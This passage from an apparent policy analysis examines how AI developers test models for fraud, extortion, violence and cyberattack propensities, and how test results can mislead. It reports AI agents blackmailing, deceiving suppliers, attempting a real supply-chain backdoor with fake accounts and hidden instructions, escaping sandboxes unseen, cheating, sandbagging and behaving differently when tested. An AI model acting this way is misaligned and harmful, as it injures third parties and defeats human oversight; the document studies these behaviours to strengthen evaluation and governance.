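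Fraud is harder to test, because someone has to be deceived. Vending-Bench, a test from the company Andon Labs, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending-machine business for a year, with instructions to make as much money as it can. It measures business skill, but also the agent's propensity to cheat, since nobody tells it to. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made more money than any earlier model, partly by lying to suppliers and promising a refund that it never paid. These were small frauds against simulated people, by a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, but they show how an ordinary commercial instruction can lead to theft by false pretense.

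AISI has a framework for testing how much models help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios, but the crime provision does not cover help to human criminals.

None of these tests addresses the $1 billion threshold directly. A developer could estimate it from a rate. Suppose that one copy of an agent steals $2,000 an hour in a realistic simulation, and that an operator could run 1,000 copies at once:

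$1,000,000,000 ÷ ($2,000 × 1,000) = 500 hours, or about three weeks

The estimate assumes that victims don't run out and that banks don't notice, both of which are doubtful. But it shows that the next test should measure how long the agent can continue before an ordinary fraud check stops it, which a benchmark score of 72% does not measure.

### Extortion

Writing a threatening email takes no special skill, so whether a model commits simple blackmail depends almost entirely on its propensity to do so. In the best-known experiment, published in June 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. Each model learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

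Those models are now far out of date, and their rates should not be quoted as if they described current models. Anthropic has since reported rates at or near zero for Claude models released from late 2025 on. The drop may reflect better training, but newer models were also probably trained on accounts of the experiment and may recognize it as a test. Even in the original experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

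A near-zero score on the published scenario is therefore weak evidence, and a developer should write new scenarios that vary the agent's motive. The executive's plan gave the agent a reason to protect itself, but extortion on the scale that the statutes describe would more likely come from an agent trying to earn money. Such an agent could threaten to publish stolen data, and stealing the data would also require hacking.

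### Murder and assault

There is no good test of whether a model would kill or injure people by itself. The closest is another scenario from the 2025 experiment, in which an executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen and the agent could cancel the emergency alert. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Anthropic described the set-up as extremely contrived, and it was, because the agent had a motive to let the executive die and could do so with a single action.

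Violence is hard to test for partly because a software agent has no body. It could hurt people by taking over industrial equipment, controlling a vehicle or robot, or persuading or paying someone else to act. Cyber ranges test for some attacks on industrial equipment. An early AISI range, for example, simulated a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. A real attack of this kind would already count as a cyberattack under the statutes, so the lack of a separate murder test is less serious.

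The other routes are mostly untested. A developer could build a simulated factory or vehicle fleet, give the agent a production target it can meet only by overriding a safety lock while a person is inside, and record what it does. It could also test whether an agent with a budget tries to hire someone for a violent task, with testers playing the people it contacts. Until such tests exist, a developer's report that it found no evidence of violent capability mostly reflects a lack of testing.

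### The incident of July 2026

The best evidence about propensity came from an accident. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges by testing seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. The agents had access to the open internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had also turned off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. Both choices were common in such testing. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to leave the rest of the internet alone.

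Agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations in ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 could not find a way into its simulated target. It searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for names associated with the fictional network. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the model found a project whose name contained one of the test's keywords, and then a developer whose email address contained another. Mythos 5 treated these coincidences as evidence that both strangers were part of the exercise.

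It then attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people will install. It offered the code to the project as a routine bug fix and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent people harmful files and planted hidden instructions meant for other AI coding tools. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reported that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

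One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it left behind. The runs were therefore not entirely independent, which matters for the statistics.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI had no system for watching these runs live. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour. By then the maintainer had refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. It admitted that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

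AISI accepts part of the blame because a faulty prompt in some runs wrongly prohibited the intended way in, which gave the agent reason to think that no permitted solution existed. The prompt can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face the same month, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests. An outside partner built all four tests and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

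### Did the model know its targets were real?

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and wrote in its reasoning that they were simulated. If a sincere mistake explains the attack, better labelling of tests might prevent another. Otherwise, the problem lies in the model and could recur in ordinary use.

AISI (2026) and Anthropic each published an investigation on 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack for AISI, simulating every response from the outside world. An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers stopped the run just before the attack, added facts to the summary suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the agent continue. Separately, they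 asked it whether attacking would be harmful and out of bounds.

Once the researchers had added about four facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 added facts. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

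This is fairly strong evidence that the model was not sincerely mistaken, since better information changed its answers but not its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning" because every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that let the agent carry on, namely that the maintainer was simulated. However, the replays were themselves simulations, and the researchers had to rely on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

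Developers can also learn from the experiment. A model that correctly answers "would this hurt a real person?" may still cause that harm while working on a hard task, so question-and-answer tests cannot measure how likely it is to do so. Explicit limits help. A drop from 25 attacks in 25 samples to 3 would be a large improvement for one added section, but relying on that alone would be reckless.

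### How often other models attack

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual. In each one, the agent had already failed several times and could attack an outsider who had nothing to do with the task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that outsider and, when it did not, the main explanation in its written reasoning.

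| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
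| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it had met or expected practical difficulties. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead, so GPT-5.5's zero is better evidence about its ability than about its propensity.

The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, and the two October investigations differ on why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents two possible explanations, improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of its runs. The newer models raised it much more often, which is why AISI does not confidently credit the training. That caution seems right,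 because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently otherwise.

AISI and OpenAI reached different conclusions about GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested it before its public release and found that it attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026). *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a rate close to the 32% in the later investigation. But OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

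Both findings can be true, because OpenAI's covers many kinds of restrictions and a model can improve on average while getting worse in one dangerous situation. Astra also correctly stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its rate in a real network might be lower. The dangerous situation matters more for the statute than the average does, and a developer with results like these should publish both.

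The simulated rates are not forecasts of real-world behaviour. In the July runs, 21% of Mythos 5's attempts (9 of 43) included some action against real outsiders, well below the 60% that went as far as trying to deliver malicious code in the simulations. Testers designed the simulations to produce this behaviour, and most work that people give to agents offers far less incentive for it.

### Grading human oversight

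A test report should record how much people were involved, and "autonomous" is too vague for this. An agent might pick its own victim while a technician watches every step, or attack a victim that a person named while nobody watches at all. A tester can grade each run on three questions:

| | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target? | A person named it | A person described the kind of target | The model chose it alone |
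| Who approved the steps? | A person approved every harmful step | A person approved some stages | Nobody |
| Who could have stopped it? | Someone watching live, with the power to stop it | Someone who would find out later | Nobody |

The July attack scores 0 for choice of target because Mythos 5 chose its own, 0 for approval because nobody approved its steps, and 1 for the ability to stop it because AISI staff could do so only after an alert about something else. The maintainer's refusal protected the project but doesn't raise the score, because the maintainer was the attack's intended victim and wasn't supervising the model. Zero Energy scores 2 for choice of target because the testers chose it, and 0 for approval because nobody approved the steps.

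It is better to report the three scores separately than to add them up, because the total can hide whether anyone was supervising the agent. If a criminal names a victim and then leaves the agent unsupervised, the scores are 2, 0 and 0. If a laboratory's agent departs from its instructions while a technician watches, ready to switch it off, the scores are 0, 0 and 2, which give the same total.

Known criminal cases mostly score higher than the tests do. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The criminal also used it to help decide which data to take and how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign by a Chinese state-backed group against about 30 organisations. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, but people selected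 the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. That case scores 2 for the target, 1 for approval and probably 2 for the ability to stop.

In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 security devices in over 55 countries. A person ran this operation too, using AI to work at a scale that would otherwise have required a team.

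These cases suggest that criminals have so far used models mainly as very fast assistants, which would leave most such attacks outside the crime provision. But the reports describe models that are now out of date, and the Zero Energy runs show that newer ones no longer need a person to make decisions. Criminals may still prefer to stay involved to make sure that the money reaches them and the agent doesn't attract attention. Some of these attacks also go undetected, and investigators often cannot tell from a victim's records whether a person or a model chose the next step.

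### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a developer gives a model 100 chances to steal, and it never does. The true rate of theft could still be about 3%. If the rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no thefts in 100 independent runs would be (1 − *p*)^100. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is:

(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A useful approximation is three divided by the number of runs. Even a 3% rate would mean about 300 thefts over 10,000 similar uses.

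| Runs with no harmful act | The true rate could be as high as | Harmful acts in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Writing thousands of test situations that differ in ways that matter is much harder than paying to run them. If each run cost $50, about as much as the fastest Zero Energy run, 30,000 runs would cost $1.5 million, which a company with over $500 million in revenue can afford. Running one scenario 30,000 times would give a precise rate for that scenario but very little information about any other.

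The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests, and that the graders notice every harmful act. After publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A developer can make the same point with a number by reporting "no thefts in 100 runs, consistent with a rate of up to 3% in these scenarios", which is far more informative than "the model did not steal".

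Records of actual use are a better source than more tests for finding very rare acts, because a widely used agent performs more tasks in a day than any laboratory can stage. But the records are useful only if they are searched properly. Anthropic's first search for cases like its hacking incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents, because the company had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other internal work. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

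## Checking whether the test results can be trusted

When a developer reports that a model is low-risk, the evidence is usually a low score or a clean record, but a weak test can produce either one as easily as a harmless model can. Readers of the transparency report can often tell whether the test was weak or the model was harmless by looking at how the developer ran the tests.

### The version and its safeguards

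Developers often test an early version of a model and then keep training it. If a company runs its weapons tests in March, adds two months of reinforcement learning and releases the model in June, the March scores come from a different model than the one released. A sound report identifies the version tested, gives the test dates and describes any later training. Results from "an early snapshot" deserve suspicion if the developer did not repeat the most important tests on the final version.

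Readers also need results with the safeguards off and on. Tests with the safeguards off measure what the model could do for someone who stole its weights or bypassed its protections, while tests with them on measure what ordinary users can get. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, so one set of ability tests can cover both, but each needs its own safeguard tests.

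Switching off a company's filters doesn't stop a model from refusing, because training also teaches it to refuse. The experiments in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) are a good example. AISI measured how often models escaped from a simulated *sandbox*, a closed-off test environment, without alerting a monitor. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs even with its safeguards off, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried. If the refusal rate was the same there, it escaped in about 16% of all runs:

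(1 − 0.64) × 0.45 ≈ 0.16

The 45% figure is the better measure of ability. Earlier models scored below 15% on the same measure, so a company that counted refusals as failures could make Mythos 5.2 look hardly more capable than those models. A report should therefore give the number of refusals and explain how the testers scored them.

### Tools, time and attempts

Poor elicitation is the easiest way to get a falsely reassuring score, and it needs no dishonesty. The number of attempts matters most when a model succeeds only occasionally. Suppose an agent completes an attack in 10% of independent attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once is:

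| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65% |
| 50 | 1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99% |

Whether to report the score for one attempt or for many depends on the crime. A hacker's agent can try 50 times in a night and can detect immediately when it has got in. Someone growing a virus may need weeks to find out that the model's instructions were wrong, so the score for a single attempt is closer to what that person would experience.

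Weak elicitation often shows in a report in one of these ways:

- The report gives a score without the number of attempts, the tools or the time limit.
- A new model does no better on dangerous tasks than an older one that is weaker at everything else.
- The report doesn't separate runs that failed from runs that stopped because of a software fault or a spent budget.
- Nobody, human or model, has ever completed the task.

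The last of these may mean that the test is broken. AISI once gave a model a cyber task that a set-up error had made impossible to solve, so a score of zero would not have measured the model's ability. The model tried to cheat. It ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems, and this set off a security alert.

Cheating distorts scores in both directions. If graders miss it, the model looks more capable than it is. If they count every cheating run as a failure, they may underrate a model that could have done the task properly but cheated because that was easier. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some cases. Readers should expect a developer to report similar counts and explain how it scored those runs.

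### Questions the model has already seen

A model that met the test questions in training will score too high. Suppose a quarter of a test has leaked, and the model answers all of the leaked questions correctly and 40% of the others:

(0.25 × 1.00) + (0.75 × 0.40) = 0.55

Leaked questions can make a model that knows 40% of the material appear to know 55%. This error is mostly harmless to a finding of low risk, because a model that scores low even with leaked questions probably lacks the ability. It becomes a problem when a developer dismisses a high score by claiming that the model had memorised the answers. That claim is a warning sign if no new, unpublished test confirms it.

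In tests of how a model behaves, such as the blackmail experiment, leakage makes the model look safer than it is, so reports should state how many of the scenarios were new.

### Thresholds and tests chosen afterwards

To check whether a developer set its threshold before testing, a reader can compare the transparency report with the framework that was public when testing began. It is a bad sign if the threshold first appears in the document that announces the result, or if the developer replaces a numerical threshold with an overall judgement after a model has exceeded that number.

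That description partly fits Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5.1. The model passed the first mark on every relevant automated test, but Anthropic found that it fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. The company had never committed to particular tests, so it broke no promise. But an outsider can't easily tell this case from one in which a company moved its threshold.

Developers can also choose which test results to publish after seeing the scores. A company could run ten tests and publish only the six most reassuring results without misstating any of them. The best defence is to compare the published tests with those for the previous model and check whether the developer explains any that are missing.

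### When a model suspects a test

Even a well-designed test may mislead if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. AISI found that the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

The figure counts how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it was certain or behaved better as a result. It also needs to be compared with how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If that happened in only 5% of real tasks, the model could tell tests from real work fairly well and might behave differently in each. If it happened in 80%, the model's good behaviour in tests would be more likely to carry over, because it would be wary in most real tasks too.

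The 96% figure matters less for capability tests than it first appears. A chemistry student can't answer a question that is beyond her just because she knows she is being tested. Recognizing a test lowers a model's score only if the model then refuses to answer or holds back. A high score is therefore good evidence of ability, but a low score needs more checking if the model may have recognized the test.

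In a propensity test, a model that suspects it is being tested may have a reason to behave well, so good behaviour is weaker evidence. Harmful behaviour still counts against the model, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even when the model has written that the situation is simulated.

Anthropic measures something closer to the effect on behaviour. It examines signals inside the model and has a second model score how much awareness of a test shaped the first model's actions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored high enough to indicate that awareness influenced a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

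A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Developers can check for this by dampening the internal signals that represent being tested and running the same scenarios again. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and saw somewhat more bad behaviour in some cases. If a report states how often a model recognised a test but doesn't include this comparison, readers can't adjust the results for the model's awareness.

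Counting suspicious remarks in a model's written reasoning is likely to miss some cases where the model suspects it is being tested. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing out any steps, problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Such a model could presumably also consider, without writing it down, whether it is being tested. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less when told that a monitor was watching.

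### Deliberate underperformance

*Sandbagging* means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. AISI's research up to late 2025, as summarised in CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), found that models could sandbag when told to, but found no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. That result is a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

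It is hard to detect when a model is holding back on a test. In December 2025, AISI published the results of a game in which one team prepared models, some of which held back, and another tried ten methods of identifying which ones did. None of the methods was reliable. A little extra training on the task was the most dependable way to recover the hidden ability, though it sometimes improved honest models too.

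In a published report, the most useful clue that a model held back is a lower score on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones of similar difficulty. This gap isn't proof, because poor elicitation by the developer would produce it too. A company hoping to release its model has little incentive to find out why a score was low, which is one reason to bring in outsiders.

### Who tests from outside

Developers give private evaluators access under contract. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that studies how well models work on their own. Anthropic's system card includes METR's report on Mythos 5.2, according to Mowshowitz's review.

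The terms can be restrictive. In 2025, METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before its release. For its report on GPT-5 later that year, METR received the model's written reasoning, which developers often keep private, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR disclosed this condition and said that none of its other published reports had a similar one.

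AISI has more freedom. The British government set it up in 2023, and by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* it had studied more than 30 leading systems. It publishes unwelcome findings about named models, including GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks, and it reported its own July incident a week after stopping the runs. But it has no power to demand a model, and in October it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It also still withholds some details. In the December study, it gave one of the newest models the code name DERWENT and did not name the developer.

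The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department and tests models before release under voluntary agreements, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The center's independence has come into question this autumn. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to two officials there. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that by November the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A president who wants American companies to move fast may not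 welcome a critical finding about one of their models, though working closer to him may also get the center's staff faster decisions.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary review for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The main terms are:

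- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified set of tests.
- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
- The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government can together choose which partners get early access.
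- Nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over fears that the order would hurt American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The 30 days in the order come before release to trusted partners, although the firm describes the review as coming before public release, as press reports often do. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 September, partners on 1 October and the public on 1 November, officials could have it two months before the public did. The order also says "up to" 30 days and sets no minimum, so a developer could offer three days.

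Hale (2026), in *We hope to sign the agreement soon*, reported that OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models for federal review by late June, when the White House urged Meta to join them. On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished the detailed framework, but it disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and it remained unpublished in mid-October.

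Critics on both the political left and right have objected to the secrecy. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that it favours the large companies that have seen the rules over open-source developers, most of whom have not. Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. That seems too strong, because the wording of the order lets a developer decline. But a company that sells to the federal government may find it awkward to decline, and nobody outside can judge how voluntary the process is until the framework is public. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose pre-release access to American models.

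The order fills only a small part of the gap in the state laws. It covers cyberattacks but not weapons, theft or violence. A developer could truthfully write in its transparency report that the government had reviewed a model, but readers would learn little from that unless they knew what the officials tested or found.

| Tester | Access | Time before release | Independence | Freedom to publish |
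|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to | Often a few weeks | The developer chooses them and may pay them | Depends on the contract |
| AISI | Unreleased models, some with safeguards off, by agreement | No public minimum | Publicly funded, but needs companies' cooperation | Publishes critical findings but withholds some details |
| CAISSI | Unreleased models, by voluntary agreement | No public minimum | Commerce Department unit with growing White House involvement | Has published some assessments, including of Chinese models |
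| Review under the order | Models with advanced cyber abilities, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Run by federal security officials | Classified tests; officials share results "as appropriate" |

None of these testers combines guaranteed access, enough time, independence and freedom to publish. AISI comes closest, but it answers to the British government and has no obligations to California.

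### What the state laws ask about outsiders

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to describe their use of third parties and disclose how far evaluators took part, but do not require them to let anyone test a model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the duty to describe third-party use a "self-described policy commitment".

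A developer can therefore comply by disclosing that no outsider took part, as long as its framework promised nothing else. A vague disclosure is harder to judge. "We worked with external experts" could describe METR spending a month with an unfiltered model or two consultants spending an afternoon with the public one. To disclose the extent of outside involvement, a developer should name the evaluators and state which version they tested, how long they had, who paid them and whether the company could edit their findings. The statutes don't list these details, but without most of them a reader can tell little about how involved the evaluators were. Calling a model "independently tested" when two consultants spent an afternoon with it might also violate the ban on misleading statements.

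### Could a state run the tests itself?

No state agency now has the power to demand access to a model for testing. If a legislature granted an agency that power, the agency would need staff who understand both AI agents and subjects such as virology or network security. These people are scarce, and AI companies want to hire them too. One person who worked on the study by Singer and colleagues has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

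Money would be less of an obstacle. To illustrate, 20 specialists at $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $8 million a year, and computing and secure facilities might add $4 million. Split among six large developers, the $12 million total would be $2 million each, or at most 0.4% of revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for administering their laws once these take effect in January 2027, but a legislature would have to extend the fees to cover testing.

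Security would be harder. AISI is a specialist institute, yet its agents attacked real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had routinely given agents internet access in cyber tests and has since stopped. After the attacks, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while several of its teams tightened internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered test design, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most testing about two months later. California's emergency office would have some security expertise to draw on because it houses the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, but defending government networks is different work from containing a model that is trying to break out of one.

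The state could test the model on the developer's computers instead of holding the weights itself. This reduces the risk of theft, but the developer might see the questions in advance or learn to recognise the state's tests. Staff without federal clearances still could not run tests of whether the model helps with nuclear weapons.

A state could more realistically repeat a sample of the developer's own tests. Suppose a company reports 30 results, of which five are badly wrong. An agency that picked three at random would include at least one of the bad results 43% of the time, and one that picked ten would do so 89% of the time:

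1 − (25 × 24 × 23) ÷ (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 0.43

A small team could repeat ten tests. This would reveal misreported scores and poor elicitation, but not a danger the developer never tested for.

### Should outside testing be compulsory?

The main argument for requiring outside scrutiny is that a company has too much to gain from a reassuring result, even if everyone involved is honest. Preparing for that scrutiny can also turn up mistakes. Anthropic's first search missed a hacking incident, which the company found only because it was assembling records to share with METR. Under current laws, a developer could avoid such discoveries by not inviting outside reviewers.

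Companies reasonably worry that an outside tester might leak trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Illinois already addresses a similar problem with auditors by letting developers require them to work on company premises, limit their note-taking and sign confidentiality agreements. The same terms could work for testers, provided they can keep enough evidence to defend a finding that the company disputes.

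Outside testing can be dangerous because it gives more people access to unfiltered models. An outside partner's faulty set-up led to all four of Anthropic's hacking incidents. A law that required outside testing without setting security standards for testers could lead to more such incidents.

For companies of this size, delay is a stronger objection than cost. A month's wait for every model would hurt a company whose rivals elsewhere did not have to wait, and it would delay improvements to safeguards. Outsiders could run their tests alongside the developer's own work, as AISI does in its pre-release testing, but they would have to repeat the important tests if the model changed before release.

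The strongest objection to requiring outside testing is the shortage of qualified testers. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates even for Illinois's audit, because financial auditors lack AI expertise and safety researchers often lack audit experience or the required independence. If a state suddenly required outside testing of every model, developers might hire whoever was available, and the most lenient firms would get the most business. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products.

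Part of the answer is for the state to assign the tester and set the fee. The state could also start by requiring outside tests only when a model exceeds the developer's cutoffs on automated tests but the company still concludes that it falls below the threshold. Outside judgement matters most in these cases because the company's conclusion depends on the opinions of people it chose. Limiting the requirement to them would take far fewer testers than requiring an outside test for every release.

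## Deciding on release and publishing the assessment

After testing, a developer compares the results with its thresholds, judges whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough, decides whether to release the model, and publishes a summary. The state laws regulate publication much more closely than the earlier steps. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments before a release, but a bad result blocks the release only if the framework includes that rule.

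### From test results to a decision

A developer often cannot tell from a test whether a model has crossed a threshold. In that case it is safer to treat the model as if it has, as Anthropic does for known weapons, because otherwise a weak test makes release easier.

If the model has crossed a threshold, or may have, the decision depends on the safeguards. Suppose a filter blocks 98% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent. An attacker who rewords a request 50 times has this chance of getting at least one answer:

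1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

If the company closes the account after three blocked requests, the chance falls sharply:

1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 6%

The filter is the same in both cases, so the share of requests it blocks is a poor basis for a release decision. Even the 6% is optimistic, since an attacker can open new accounts and reuse any wording that works. The developer needs to know how often a determined attacker succeeds against all the safeguards together.

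If the safeguards are not good enough, the company can delay the release, limit it to approved customers, or keep the model for its own use. If it keeps the model for its own use, it must send the state confidential summaries instead of publishing a transparency report.

OpenAI strengthened its protections before it formally rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, while it secured its research environments. It released Astra two days after the rating, which was too little time to build most of those protections.

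#### Who decides

The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the laws do not require anyone to name the person who approves a release. Governance was a weak point in companies' frameworks before California's law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the median framework 20% for risk governance, compared with a "peer ceiling" of 75%.

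The people who decide whether to release a model are under pressure to find it safe. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy, wrote that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Declaring otherwise could have meant slowing down while competitors kept building. Gallagher, who quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Karnofsky did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

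Before the release, a developer should write down which version it tested, how each result compares with its threshold, what risk remains, who approved the release and who disagreed. The laws do not require this record, but it could help in court. If the developer relies on the good-faith exception to the ban on misleading statements, a dated record will be much better evidence than an explanation written after a complaint.

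### What the report must contain

The basic report required of every frontier developer must include the developer's website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. None of these items concerns the model's dangers. A developer with $400 million in revenue could complete the report in half a page without mentioning that its model gives expert-level help with nerve agents.

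A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments under its framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to fulfil the framework for this model.

The words "under its framework" limit what the first two summaries must cover. If staff run an unplanned test of whether the model will hire someone to commit violence, and the framework doesn't cover such tests, the company need not summarise it. But if the test showed that the model would do so, and the company still described the model as low-risk, leaving out the result could make that description misleading.

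The summary of other steps is easy to overlook. If a developer promises in its framework that a safety committee will review every model, it should confirm in the report that the committee reviewed this one. Readers can then check each promise in the framework against the report.

A system card can serve as the report, but these cards are long. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September card, puts that card's length at more than 200 pages. Developers must publish the report "clearly and conspicuously", which is hard to do when its four summaries are scattered through a document that long. An index listing the pages for each summary would solve the problem, but no state requires one.

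#### The machine-readable version

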